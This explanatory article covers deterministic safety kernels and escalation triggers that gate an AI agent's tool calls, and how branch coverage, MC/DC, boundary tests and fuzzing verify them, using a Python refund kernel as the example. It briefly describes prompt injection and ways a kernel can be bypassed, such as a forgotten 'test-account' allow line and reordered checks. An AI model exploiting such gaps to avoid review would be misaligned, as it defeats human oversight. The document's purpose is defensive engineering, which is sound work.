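# Branch coverage of safety kernels and escalation triggers in AI agents, and what it shows about safety

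## Agents, safety kernels, escalation triggers and branch coverage

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, payments or a command line, together with the software that runs it. Models make mistakes and outsiders can trick them, so engineers often put a small piece of ordinary code, called a safety kernel, between the model and its tools. The kernel checks every action the model proposes, then allows it, denies it or hands it to a human. Engineers test the kernel like other critical code, by running it on example inputs, comparing its answers with the right ones, and measuring how much of the code ran. One such measure, branch coverage, is the share of decision outcomes in the code (each "if" being true and being false) that the tests have executed at least once. Many engineers insist on 100% branch coverage for a safety kernel and also want a test for every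 escalation trigger, meaning every condition that calls in a human, but they disagree about how much this improves safety.

### From a proposal to an action

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer sends it a list of tools along with the conversation, giving each tool's name, description and argument format. One example tool in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* issues refunds for lost orders. To request a refund, the model includes a tool call in its reply, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, such as the amount. No money moves until the developer's program runs the operation. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the program then returns the result to the model, which may request another tool. The program repeats this cycle until the model replies without requesting a tool.

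The harness is the program that feeds the model its context, reads its output and carries out its tool calls. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) puts the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, at more than 196,000 lines of code. The safety kernel is tiny by comparison. It runs after the harness receives a tool call and before the call executes.

The kernel's position matters as much as its contents. Anthropic also offers tools, such as web search, that run on its own servers. Their results usually reach the developer after the call has finished, so a kernel inside the developer's harness cannot stop the call. Engineers call a system's guarantee that no action can take effect without passing through the kernel "complete mediation", and tests of the kernel's own code cannot establish it.

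### Why the kernel is deterministic

The kernel always returns the same answer for the same inputs, which the model is not guaranteed to do. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a kernel for agents, and its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* lists the reasons for not relying on the model to police itself. Nobody can predict the model's output, and it can confidently invent harmful actions. It also does not reliably separate instructions from data, so a sentence in a customer's email can work as a command (prompt injection). AWS concludes that developers should treat the model as an untrusted party and put the check outside it. A rule in the model's prompt is open to the same manipulation.

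Determinism also makes the kernel easier to test than the model. One run shows what a deterministic function does with an input until somebody changes the code, but a model may respond differently to the same input on the next run. Branch coverage also can't measure how the model handles refunds, because nobody wrote that behavior as an "if" statement that a test could execute.

Several recent designs follow this pattern. The gate in *KAIJU* (2026) makes three checks in order of the resources they use, none of which involves a language model. The tool must belong to an allowed set, *t* ∈ *S*. The action's impact score must not exceed the lower of two ceilings, *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(σ, *c*), where *p* stands for the arguments of the call, σ is the ceiling for the declared intent and *c* is the cap on that particular tool. A separate clearance service must also return "allow". The integer comparison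 is trivial to test, but the function *I* is harder because it has to rate a harmless diagnostic command lower than a destructive one typed into the same command line.

*AgentKernel* (2026) likewise uses fixed lists of permitted actions for its main path, which a confused or manipulated model cannot weaken, and adds an optional language-model check for ambiguous or high-impact cases. Only the fixed part of such a system is a safety kernel by the definition used here. A gate of this kind has also been commercially available since March 2026, when AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request before granting access.

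### Escalation triggers

Some actions, such as a $5,000 refund, may be proper but still deserve a second look before they are allowed or denied. An escalation trigger is a condition that, when true, hands that decision to a human. *ElephantBroker* (2026) sorts actions into four levels of oversight: the agent proceeds freely, proceeds with a log entry, waits for a human to approve, or stops. Each type of action has a minimum level, which the system's safety checks can raise but not lower.

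AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends pausing only high-risk operations, before execution, and giving the reviewer enough context to judge them. AWS explains that reviewers who see every action start to approve without reading, while an agent whose actions are never reviewed has unlimited autonomy. It also warns that without explicit criteria for escalation, some dangerous actions go ahead unreviewed while harmless ones wait in a queue. Once the criteria are written as code, a tester can check whether each one fires when it should.

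### The refund kernel

A small example makes the rest concrete. A shop's customer-service agent can propose refunds, and the following kernel, written in Python, rules on each proposal:

```python
def decide(action, score, amount, recipient):
    if action not in ALLOWED:                     return "deny"
    if score is None:                             return "escalate"
    if amount > 500 or recipient not in KNOWN:    return "escalate"
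    if score >= 0.8:                              return "escalate"
    return "allow"
```

`ALLOWED` is the shop's list of permitted actions, and `KNOWN` is its list of recipients on file. The score is another program's rating of the action's risk, from 0 to 1, and `None` is Python's value for something missing. Python runs the lines in order and stops at the first `return` it reaches. The kernel first denies any action that is not on the list. It escalates a permitted action if the score is missing, if the amount exceeds 500 or the recipient is unknown, or if the score is at least 0.8. It allows all other actions.

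If the kernel compared the score with 0.8 before checking whether it was missing, a missing score would crash the program, because Python cannot compare `None` with a number. The kernel checks for a missing score first, so it is fail-closed on this point, meaning that it denies or escalates when an input is missing, invalid or unrecognised.

The inputs also differ in how trustworthy they are. The action and the amount come from the model's tool call, where a manipulated model can put anything. The list of known recipients comes from the shop's records. AWS makes the same distinction in an example about discounts, where the customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the quantity ordered comes from the model. The risk score comes from the other program, and the kernel compares it with 0.8 even if that program calculated it badly.

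The last line of the design is suspect because it allows everything that no earlier line caught. If a programmer forgets an escalation rule, refunds that should have gone to a human go through. Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write their rules, has the opposite default. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, it denies any request that matches no rule, so a forgotten permission blocks a legitimate refund. Customers will tell the shopkeeper about a blocked refund, but the shopkeeper may never hear about one that went through without review.

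### Four decisions, eight outcomes, five tests

A decision is the whole true-or-false expression that an "if" tests. A condition is one of the simple comparisons inside it. The refund kernel has four decisions, and each can come out true or false, which makes eight outcomes. Five tests reach all eight:

| Test | Action | Score | Amount | Recipient | Expected answer | Outcomes reached for the first time |
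|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | delete account | 0.1 | 40 | known | deny | first decision true |
| Missing score | refund | none | 40 | known | escalate | first false, second true |
| Large refund | refund | 0.1 | 600 | known | escalate | second false, third true |
| High score | refund | 0.9 | 40 | known | escalate | third false, fourth true |
| Harmless refund | refund | 0.1 | 40 | known | allow | fourth false |

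The recipient column shows that no test had an unknown recipient. The kernel has four escalation triggers but only three decisions, because its third line joins two triggers with "or". When the amount is 600, the first condition is true, so Python skips the recipient check (short-circuit evaluation). If the programmer had forgotten that check and written only `amount > 500`, all five tests would still have passed.

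Whether a coverage figure reveals this depends on what it counts. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for people who assess aviation software, ranks the usual coverage measures from weak to strong.

**Statement coverage** is the share of statements that tests have run. The kernel has nine statements, four `if`s and five `return`s, and the five tests run them all. In this code, running every statement also covers every branch, because each true outcome leads to its own `return` and the last `return` runs only when every decision is false. This is not true of all code. *Branch coverage measurement*, from the manual of coverage.py, a coverage tool for Python, shows a function in which an `if` sets a variable and has no `else`. One test with the condition true runs every statement but never produces the false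 outcome.

Line coverage is an even weaker measure than statement coverage. The harmless refund alone touches all five lines in the body of `decide` but reaches only four of the eight outcomes.

**Branch coverage**, which Hayhurst and colleagues call decision coverage, requires tests that produce both outcomes of each decision. The five tests cover all 8 outcomes. The tutorial illustrates decision coverage with the decision "A or B", which has the same form as the kernel's third line. It uses one test with A true and B false, and another with both false. These two tests give full decision coverage, but they would give the same results if the decision were just "A".

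**Condition coverage** requires each condition to be true at least once and false at least once. The kernel has five conditions and so ten condition outcomes, of which the tests cover nine. In theory, tests could meet this requirement without making every decision both true and false. A refund of 600 to a known recipient and one of 40 to a stranger would make each condition in the third line true once and false once, yet the decision would be true both times. This cannot happen in Python, because the recipient check does not run for the first refund and so has no outcome to count.

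**Modified condition/decision coverage** (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself. US aviation authorities expect it for the most critical airborne software. The third line of the kernel needs three cases: a large refund to a known recipient, a small refund to an unknown one, and a small refund to a known one. The five tests include the first and third cases, so only the second needs a new test.

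MC/DC requires relatively few tests. A decision with *n* independent conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. For the kernel's third line, that is three tests instead of four. For a decision with 36 conditions, it is 37 instead of almost 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests per second. Decisions that large exist but are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce counts from the software of five airborne systems, in which more than four fifths of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition. Branch coverage and condition coverage are equivalent for single-condition decisions, so they can differ only in the remaining fifth or less.

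### The same tests, two percentages

Coverage tools don't keep to the textbook names. coverage.py records which line of a program follows which. From the kernel's third line, execution can leave the function or go on to the fourth line, and the five tests do both, so the tool reports no missing branch. OpenClover, a Java tool, has a glossary entry, *branch coverage*, that describes a similar rule, under which the tool records whether the whole expression came out both true and false. A Java version of the refund kernel would score 100% in OpenClover with the same five tests.

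JaCoCo, another coverage tool for Java, would report 90%. JaCoCo's *Coverage Counters* explains that the tool works on the compiled program instead of the source text. In *What kind of branching coverage is measured by Jacoco*, Carsten (2016), a software-testing trainer, told the tool's developers that the model answers to a well-known textbook exercise did not reach 100% in JaCoCo. One of the developers, Evgeny Mandrikov, replied that the compiler breaks a test of three conditions joined by "and" into three nested "if"s. These have six possible jumps, and JaCoCo counts them all. An "or" also becomes a series of jumps, so JaCoCo counts four outcomes for the kernel's third line and ten for the whole kernel. The tests cover nine of the ten, missing only the jump that an unknown recipient would cause.

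LLVM's *Source-based Code Coverage*, the manual for a coverage tool for languages such as C and C++, also describes counting branches for each individual condition, so the tool would give nine out of ten. In the manual's sample report, the second half of an "or" shows "True: 0" even though every line of the file counts as covered. No test could make that half true, because both halves are the same variable and the program checks the second only when the first is false. So 100% is sometimes impossible under this stricter count. JaCoCo does not measure MC/DC, and LLVM does so only on request.

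A team that promises "100% branch coverage" could therefore mean either of two things, which for this kernel differ by an entire escalation trigger. From here on, branch coverage counts whole decisions, and by that count the five tests reach 100%.

### What makes an answer right

All of these measures concern which code ran. Checking whether the result is right takes a test oracle, which for the five tests is the column of expected answers in the table. A script that called `decide` five times and discarded the answers would get the same coverage. The aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote counts code as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirements, which coverage tools don't do.

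Test oracles can be weak in practice. An AWS tutorial tests a refund rule by submitting a refund of 750 and printing the response. The expected result appears only in a code comment, "Should DENY", so whoever reads the output has to judge whether the test passed. In AWS's introduction to Cedar, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule meant to enforce it is `amount < 500`, which excludes a refund of exactly $500. A tester who tries that amount will find the mismatch only if they take the expected result from the requirement rather than the code. According to the aviation guidance, people who write tests from the code naturally tend to take whatever it does as the expected result.

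### Coverage in real agents

Most agents' tests are far from full branch coverage. Xiong and colleagues studied ten widely used open-source agents, focusing on the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads tool calls and decides whether to run them. The developers' own tests covered an average of 41% of the branches in that code, ranging from 7% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 83% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. The study used different coverage tools for Python and TypeScript, so the ten figures may not be based on the same definition of a branch.

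Xiong and colleagues also drew a random sample of 700 decisions from this code and sorted them by what they do. Tests had tried every outcome for about a quarter of the sample and had never reached half of it. Policy guards, the category closest to a safety kernel, had the best coverage, with every outcome tested for 15 of the 30 in the sample. Thirty is a small number, however, and the researchers explain the_result by noting that a test can often replace the policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" or "deny" on command, which makes both outcomes easy to reach. Such a test checks what the harness does with a denial, but not whether the real policy would have issued one.

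Engineers draw four different conclusions from this. Some hold that a safety kernel should have full branch coverage at minimum, because in code this short an outcome that nobody has ever run is an avoidable risk. Others consider the percentage a poor measure of tests, since the five refund tests score 100% and would still pass if the recipient check were removed. Advocates of formal verification would rather prove mathematically that the kernel follows its rules for every possible input than rely on examples. A fourth group argues that the other three examine the wrong thing, because money leaves the shop through the combined behaviour of the model, harness, kernel and tools, and only tests of the whole agent can show that behaviour.

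## The case for full branch coverage of a safety kernel

The demand for a security component small enough to test completely predates AI agents by half a century. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to keep a malicious user away from other people's secrets. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. A safety kernel does the same job for the actions of an AI agent.

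### Small enough to test completely

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. Users must not be able to tamper with it, programs must not be able to bypass it, and it must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". It has to be small because the security of the whole computer depends on it, so somebody must be able to show that it works correctly in all cases. Otherwise, Anderson argued, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

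Honeywell's operating system GCOS III had no checking mechanism small enough to test completely. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. The harness of an agent such as OpenClaw has much the same problem today, which is a good reason to move the critical decisions into a kernel of a few dozen lines.

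The panel also distrusted the usual alternative of having skilled attackers ("tiger teams") try to break in. Every known team had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that even if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown, because the outcome depends so much on who is on the team. Complete testing of a small part of the system promised positive evidence that a failed attack could not provide.

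Anderson wanted assurance about all cases, whereas full branch coverage requires only one test of each branch outcome. Its supporters therefore call it a minimum. A team that has never run some of its kernel's branch outcomes cannot claim to have tested the kernel completely.

### What a kernel can rule out

The panel's concern was secrecy. Rushby (1989) asked in *Kernels for Safety?* whether the same design could also prevent accidents, and concluded that a kernel can rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. It cannot rule out faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something it should. Rushby (1993) explains in *Critical System Properties* that a kernel influences the software above it only through what it withholds. If the kernel offers no way to do something and no other way exists, the rest of the software cannot do it. The refund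 kernel can stop an unreviewed payment of 5,000, but it cannot make the agent pay a customer the 40 that the shop owes. A kernel can also require approval before payment, but it cannot make the reviewer read the request.

Rushby also stated what a designer has to show before relying on a kernel:

∀α ∈ op\* : P(α)

Here *op* is the set of all operations, inside and outside the kernel, and *op*\* is the set of all sequences of those operations. *P* is the safety predicate, which is true as long as the system is safe. The formula means that *P* holds after any sequence of operations, even if the rest of the software is faulty or malicious. This suits an agent whose model an outsider may have manipulated.

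Writing *P* down can itself reveal a missing rule. Suppose *P* is "no single refund above 500 has gone out without a human's approval". The refund kernel keeps this true after any sequence of proposals, provided that every payment goes through it. Now suppose *P* is "no customer has received more than 500 in one day without a human's approval". Two unapproved refunds of 300 to the same customer on the same day make this false, because `decide` checks each refund without any record of earlier ones. Tests could cover every branch of `decide` without revealing the problem, since the code has no branch for a daily limit.

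*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) draws two practical requirements from Rushby's condition. The kernel must control every variable that the safety predicate mentions, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to make the predicate false. "No risky refund goes out unreviewed" fails the first requirement, because another program decides how risky a refund is. "No refund with a score of 0.8 or more goes out unreviewed" is a weaker guarantee, but the kernel can enforce it if it receives the score intact.

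### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann chose traffic lights because everyone understands the rules and the software is nevertheless complicated. It reacts to sensors in the road, messages from a network, commands typed at the control panel and approaching emergency vehicles, and its source code can exceed 10 megabytes. The kernel inside it has only seven operations, such as turning one direction's light green or registering an error. It has to maintain four rules:

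- In normal operation and in planned flashing operation, at least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light.
- Except in the flashing mode used for start-up and errors, a light may leave red only after every conflicting light has been red for its clearance period.
- In normal operation, a light stays yellow for a minimum time, which a traffic engineer sets at between 3 and 25.5 seconds for each direction.
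- After an error, the lights keep flashing for a minimum period, between 6 and 16 seconds.

The rest of the software can change a light only by calling one of the kernel's operations. When it requests a red light, the kernel checks that the light has been yellow for long enough and rejects the request if it hasn't. A bug in the other 10 megabytes may therefore hold up traffic, but it cannot make the controller command green lights in two conflicting directions.

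Nobody can try every sequence of operations, because there are infinitely many, so Ammann looked at the last operation in an arbitrary sequence and asked which operations could break a given rule. Only two of the seven could break the clearance rule, and only one could break the rule about yellow. He then showed that the checks built into those operations prevent this. The argument fits on two pages because the kernel is small.

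Ammann worked to keep the safety kernel small. Traffic engineers also set a minimum green time, but he left that out of the kernel because cutting a green light short annoys drivers without endangering them, and an approaching ambulance may require it. For an agent, the equivalent would be to keep rules about tone or efficiency out of the safety kernel, because every extra rule adds branches to test.

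His argument concerns a mathematical specification, which he then translated informally into the programming language Ada. In the printed excerpt, the lists of permitted values for two types are swapped, so the compiler would reject the program. But a check that used the wrong direction's delay would still compile, and somebody would have to run the code to find the mistake.

### Why every outcome needs a test

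Suppose the programmer of the refund kernel typed "allow" instead of "escalate" on the line that handles a missing score. Only a test with a missing score can reveal the mistake, because tests with valid scores never run that line, no matter how many of them pass. The case for full coverage depends only on the fact that tests cannot expose mistakes in code they never run, so it holds even though covered code can still be wrong, as critics of coverage point out.

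This matters especially in a safety kernel, because its most important outcomes are rare in ordinary use. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, Knight and Wika described an experimental brain surgery device that moves a small magnet through the patient's brain with electric coils. The coil currents must drop to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second, or if the device's cameras lose sight of it during a move. The total X-ray dose in one operation must stay below 100 millirem. They found 42 such rules for this device and 43 for a research reactor. When nothing goes wrong, the emergency outcomes of these rules never occur, so without deliberate tests the code for them may first run in an emergency.

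Ordinary traffic tests rare outcomes poorly. If a score is missing in one refund out of 10,000, a replay of 1,000 randomly chosen past refunds has about a 90% chance of containing no missing scores. The shop would need to replay about 30,000 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A tester who sees the gap in the coverage report can test the case with a single call, passing `None` to `decide`.

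Full branch coverage is also practical, because each branch of a safety kernel takes only a few minutes to test. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) presents the kernel as a way to verify the properties of a small program instead of a large amount of application software. In a chain of rules like the refund kernel, where each "if" leads straight to an answer, each additional rule needs about one more test, so twenty rules need about 21. The tests involve no real payments, and each needs only one run because the kernel is deterministic.

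### How aviation uses coverage

Aviation has the most developed rules for coverage. DO-178C is the guidance that developers normally follow to get airborne software approved. It replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept the coverage measures that Hayhurst and colleagues explain in their tutorial on the older document. The measure depends on how much harm a failure of the software could do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required coverage of the code |
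|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement coverage and branch coverage |
| C | Major | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | None, though tests must cover the high-level requirements |

A team that demands 100% branch coverage of its safety kernel has thus adopted one part of the level B standard. The other part is the order of work. Aviation engineers first write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and check that every requirement has tests. They measure which parts of the code those tests ran only after that. The order matters because tests written from the code to raise the coverage percentage cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

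In this scheme, the engineers have to find out why a branch was not executed. The tests may be incomplete. For example, nobody may have tested a missing score, although the requirements include that case. The requirements may also be incomplete. The programmer may have handled missing scores sensibly even though nobody had written down what should happen. The engineers then correct the requirement before they write the test. The branch may also be dead code, which no input can reach and which they should remove. Finally, it may be deactivated code, such as a rule for another country's shops, which is deliberately included but switched off in this version. The engineers then have to show that it cannot become active by accident.

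Coverage can also reveal code that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer, while trying out the payment system, put this line at the top of the refund kernel and forgot to remove it:

```python
    if recipient == "test-account":               return "allow"
```

Anyone who can get the agent to name that recipient can now have any amount paid to it, and all five refund tests still pass. A tester who works only from the requirements has no reason to try "test-account", since it isn't in any of them. The coverage report, however, shows that the tests reached nine of ten outcomes and gives the line where the tenth is missing. According to official guidance quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues, tests based on requirements show that the intended functions work, and a main purpose of measuring coverage is to add confidence that there are no unintended ones.

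### Why MC/DC needs about n + 1 tests

At level A, the tests must also isolate the effect of each condition. Ammann's check before a red light has two conditions, that the light is yellow and that it has been yellow for long enough. In the first test both are true, and the kernel grants the request. In the second only the first condition is false, and in the third only the second is false. The third test covers the danger the rule exists to prevent, a light that has not been yellow for long enough. A tester who needed only a true and a false outcome could have skipped it, because the first two tests already produce both.

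The same pattern works for any number of conditions joined by "and". One test makes all *n* conditions true, and *n* more tests each make a different one false. Comparing each of these with the first test isolates the effect of one condition. Because all the comparisons share the first test, this takes *n* + 1 tests, instead of the 2ⁿ needed to cover every combination. For conditions joined by "or", the shared test makes them all false, and each of the other tests makes a different one true.

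In decisions that mix "and" and "or", the comparisons may not all be able to share one test, but the minimum is still *n* + 1 tests. We can show this by drawing a dot for each test and, for each condition, a line between the two tests that isolate it. The tests at either end of a line differ only in that condition. The lines cannot form a closed loop, because returning to the starting test would mean changing each condition back, and each condition has only one line. Drawing *n* lines without a loop takes at least *n* + 1 dots. Aviation authorities also accept a looser form of MC/DC, which lets other conditions change as long as they do not affect the result and sometimes needs fewer tests.

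Hayhurst and colleagues give an example in which the extra strictness of MC/DC exposes a fault. The requirement is "A and exactly one of B and C". The programmer typed B where A should be, so the code computes "B and exactly one of B and C". The first four rows below are the tests that engineers had written from the requirement:

| Test | A | B | C | Required answer | Answer of the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
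| 1 | false | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | true | false | false |
| Missing | true | false | true | true | false |

All four tests pass, and they give full branch coverage because the decision comes out both true and false. They do not give MC/DC, which requires a test in which B is false and the "exactly one" part still affects the answer. The faulty code allows no such test, because a false B makes the whole expression false. When the engineer goes back to the requirement to construct one, they find that the last row should give true and discover the typing error. If A had been in the right place, the original four tests would have been enough.

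Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* mentions an industry survey in which many aviation developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Those developers test entire airborne systems with thousands of decisions, so their complaints apply less to a kernel with four. The complaints are also a strong reason to keep the kernel that small.

### SQLite's seventeen years of full coverage

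SQLite, a database engine that other programs include as a library, is a long-running example of full coverage. It has about 156,000 lines of C code and 590 times as much test code. SQLite's *TH3* says the developers designed a new set of tests to support the rigorous standards of DO-178B because some makers of aircraft electronics were interested in the engine. They started in September 2008 and reached 100% MC/DC ten months later. Every release since August 2009 has had 100% MC/DC and 100% branch coverage.

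Both figures cover SQLite's core but not extensions such as full-text search. The developers also count branches in the compiled program, which is the stricter method. The five refund tests would fall short of 100% by that count.

SQLite's developers call full coverage extremely effective for finding and preventing bugs, and they value it most when they change the code. Because the tests exercise every branch, the developers can be confident that a change in one place has not had unintended effects elsewhere. They say many of SQLite's new features and speed improvements would have been impossible without that confidence. The tests needed for full coverage take less than five minutes on a workstation, so the developers can run them during everyday work. A safety kernel also changes whenever a company gives its agent a new tool or spending limit, and a misplaced rule can change the result of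 an old one.

This is the developers' judgment of their own work. They have no version of SQLite built without full coverage to compare it with, and they use many other kinds of test at the same time. They also say that maintaining MC/DC is laborious and probably not worth the effort for a typical application, but they consider it justified for a library that so many other programs depend on. A similar argument applies to a safety kernel, since every action of the agent depends on it and it is thousands of times smaller than SQLite.

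SQLite's developers do not treat the coverage percentage as proof that their tests are good. To measure coverage, they compile SQLite with extra instructions that count branches, so the program they measure differs slightly from the one they release. They run the tests again on the release version and compare the results. Any difference points to a fault in SQLite or in the compiler, and they have run into bugs in all three compilers they use.

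They also check whether the tests would fail if a branch went wrong. A script changes the more than 20,000 branch instructions one at a time, so that the program always or never jumps there, and runs the tests after each change. If the tests still pass, either the branch does nothing useful or the tests are too weak. Some branches only make the program faster, and the developers mark these so that the script skips them. They have also added markers at 1,184 places in the code for situations that the tests must produce, often values on either side of a limit. With such markers in the refund kernel, the tests would have to include refunds of exactly 500 and of 501, which the five tests lack.

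### Checks that should never fire

Requiring 100% branch coverage creates a problem for defensive code, which checks for situations the programmer believes cannot occur. If the programmer is right, no test can reach the branch, and the easiest way to get to 100% is to delete the check. That would be a mistake in a safety kernel, because the check is there in case the programmer is wrong.

SQLite's developers keep such checks and label each condition `ALWAYS` if they expect it to be true every time, or `NEVER` if they expect it to be false every time. The labels have different effects in three versions of the program. In the released version they do nothing, so the check works normally and protects the user. In most test versions, the program stops with an error if the condition has the unexpected value, so the developers learn that their assumption was wrong. In the version for measuring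 coverage, the label replaces the condition with a fixed "true" or "false", so there is no branch to count. The developers run the tests on all three versions and require identical results.

SQLite's 100% coverage therefore includes every branch in the core except those the developers have labelled as impossible. The exception is reasonable if the labels are few, visible in the code and tested wherever possible. A team that quietly excluded hard-to-test lines from its coverage report could report the same percentage while testing much less of its code.

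### Coverage and fuzzing pull against each other

SQLite had maintained full MC/DC for five years when Michal Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop in 2014. The tool does fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs in search of failures. It tracks which paths each input takes through the program, then keeps and varies the inputs that cause new behaviour, whereas older fuzzers generated inputs blindly. It found many problems in SQLite. Most were internal checks that failed in obscure circumstances, but it also found a fair number of crashes and a few wrong answers.

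The developers concluded that MC/DC and fuzzing are in tension. MC/DC discourages defensive code because its branches are hard to reach in a test, and a fuzzer is more likely to find a harmful path in a program with less defensive code. In their experience, code with full MC/DC tends to be more vulnerable to fuzzing, and code that withstands fuzzing well tends to have much less than full MC/DC. They found MC/DC good for making software reliable in normal use and fuzzing good for making it resistant to deliberate attack. The labels for defensive checks reduce this conflict but don't remove it, because a developer still has to think of a check before labelling it.

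They chose to do both, maintaining 100% MC/DC while now spending most of their testing compute on fuzzing. Their own fuzzer alters the database file and the database commands together, and tries at least half a billion cases a day. Since they introduced it, reports from outside fuzzers have almost stopped. They save the most interesting inputs and rerun them as ordinary tests. They also argue that coverage makes fuzzing more useful, because they can fix the problems a fuzzer finds quickly and with little risk of breaking something else.

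The conflict matters for a safety kernel because an attacker who has tricked the model can choose the amount and recipient that the kernel receives. But it should be milder there than in SQLite. The tests behind SQLite's full coverage use only its public functions, so they may be unable to reach a check deep inside the program. A tester of the kernel can call `decide` directly. Even if the harness is supposed to reject negative refunds first, the programmer can add a check for them to the kernel, and the tester can cover it by passing in −40.

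## Testing every escalation condition

Because tests can call `decide` directly, it is also easy to test each escalation trigger separately. This matters because a broken trigger is hard to notice from outside. If the programmer forgot the recipient check, refunds would go to strangers without any request for approval, and the reviewer would see the same empty queue as on a day when no refund needed approval.

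The American power company FirstEnergy had this problem on August 14, 2003. Three of its high-voltage lines shut down after touching trees, but the alarm software in its control room had locked up. According to The Register (2004), the alarm failed silently, so operators trusted outdated screens and discounted phone warnings about the grid. FirstEnergy had no periodic check that would have reported the failure. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, by the grid-reliability organisation NERC, estimates that FirstEnergy's support staff did not know the alarm had failed for at least 40 minutes. The blackout reached 50 million people. A US-Canadian task force called it largely preventable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

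### From the written policy to eight tests

As in aviation, the tester starts from the written policy rather than the code:

- Deny any action that is not on the permitted list, whatever else is true of it.
- Escalate a permitted action if its risk score is missing.
- Escalate it if the amount is more than 500.
- Escalate it if the recipient is not on file.
- Escalate it if the risk score is 0.8 or more.
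- Allow everything else.

None of the original five tests covers the fourth rule. This gap is easier to see here than in the code, where one line checks both the recipient and the amount. The sixth test is therefore a refund of 40 to an unknown recipient, with a score of 0.1, and the kernel should escalate it.

NASA's software handbook recommends rewriting a requirement, if possible, so that it does not combine several conditions. The refund policy already has one condition per rule. If the programmer also checked the amount and the recipient in separate "if" statements, the kernel would have ten branch outcomes, and the original five tests would reach only nine. An ordinary coverage report would then show that a test was missing.

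With the "or" left in place, the sixth test completes MC/DC for that line. It differs from the harmless refund only in the recipient, just as the large refund differs only in the amount. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) calls this stricter form of MC/DC "unique-cause". The score is 0.1 in all three tests. If the stranger's refund had a score of 0.9, the kernel would escalate it and the test would pass even without a recipient check.

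The two limits also need tests at their exact values. A refund of exactly 500 is not "more than 500", so it should go through, while a score of exactly 0.8 should go to a human. A programmer can easily type `>=` for `>` or the reverse, and amounts of 40 and 600 or scores of 0.1 and 0.9 will not reveal the mistake. These two tests bring the total to eight:

| Test | Action | Score | Amount | Recipient | Expected answer | A mistake it catches |
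|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | delete account | 0.1 | 40 | known | deny | no check of the permitted list |
| Missing score | refund | none | 40 | known | escalate | a missing score counts as safe |
| Large refund | refund | 0.1 | 600 | known | escalate | no amount limit |
| High score | refund | 0.9 | 40 | known | escalate | no score limit |
| Harmless refund | refund | 0.1 | 40 | known | allow | the kernel escalates everything |
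| Unknown recipient | refund | 0.1 | 40 | unknown | escalate | no recipient check |
| Exactly 500 | refund | 0.1 | 500 | known | allow | `>=` instead of `>` |
| Exactly 0.8 | refund | 0.8 | 40 | known | escalate | `>` instead of `>=` |

The test values could still be closer to the limits. If the programmer typed 550 instead of 500, all eight tests would pass, because none has an amount between 500 and 600. Changing the large refund from 600 to 500.01 would catch this without an extra test. Giving the refund of exactly 500 a score of 0.79 would also catch a score limit mistyped as 0.7.

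A trigger can also fail at its threshold if another program calculates the score with a rounding error. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) adds up weighted ratings of the tool, its arguments and the context, and requires approval when the total is at or above a threshold. In Python, 0.1 + 0.7 equals 0.7999999999999999. If the threshold is 0.8, an action whose ratings should total exactly 0.8 could therefore go through unreviewed, even though the trigger passes a test that supplies 0.8 as the score. Scoring in whole numbers from 0 to 100 avoids this problem.

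### Precedence and combinations

Suppose a programmer moves the permitted-list check to the end of the kernel, just before `return "allow"`. All eight tests still pass, with full branch coverage, because the forbidden action they include passes every other check. But if a request to delete an account has a score of 0.9, the kernel now escalates it instead of denying it, and a hurried reviewer might approve something the policy forbids. To catch this, the tester adds a test in which a forbidden action has a high score and the expected result is "deny".

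Systems resolve such conflicts differently. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) run in a fixed order, and the first one to reject an action determines the outcome. When several approval policies match, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the one with the highest priority. Either way, reordering the list or editing a priority can change the outcome even if every condition stays the same.

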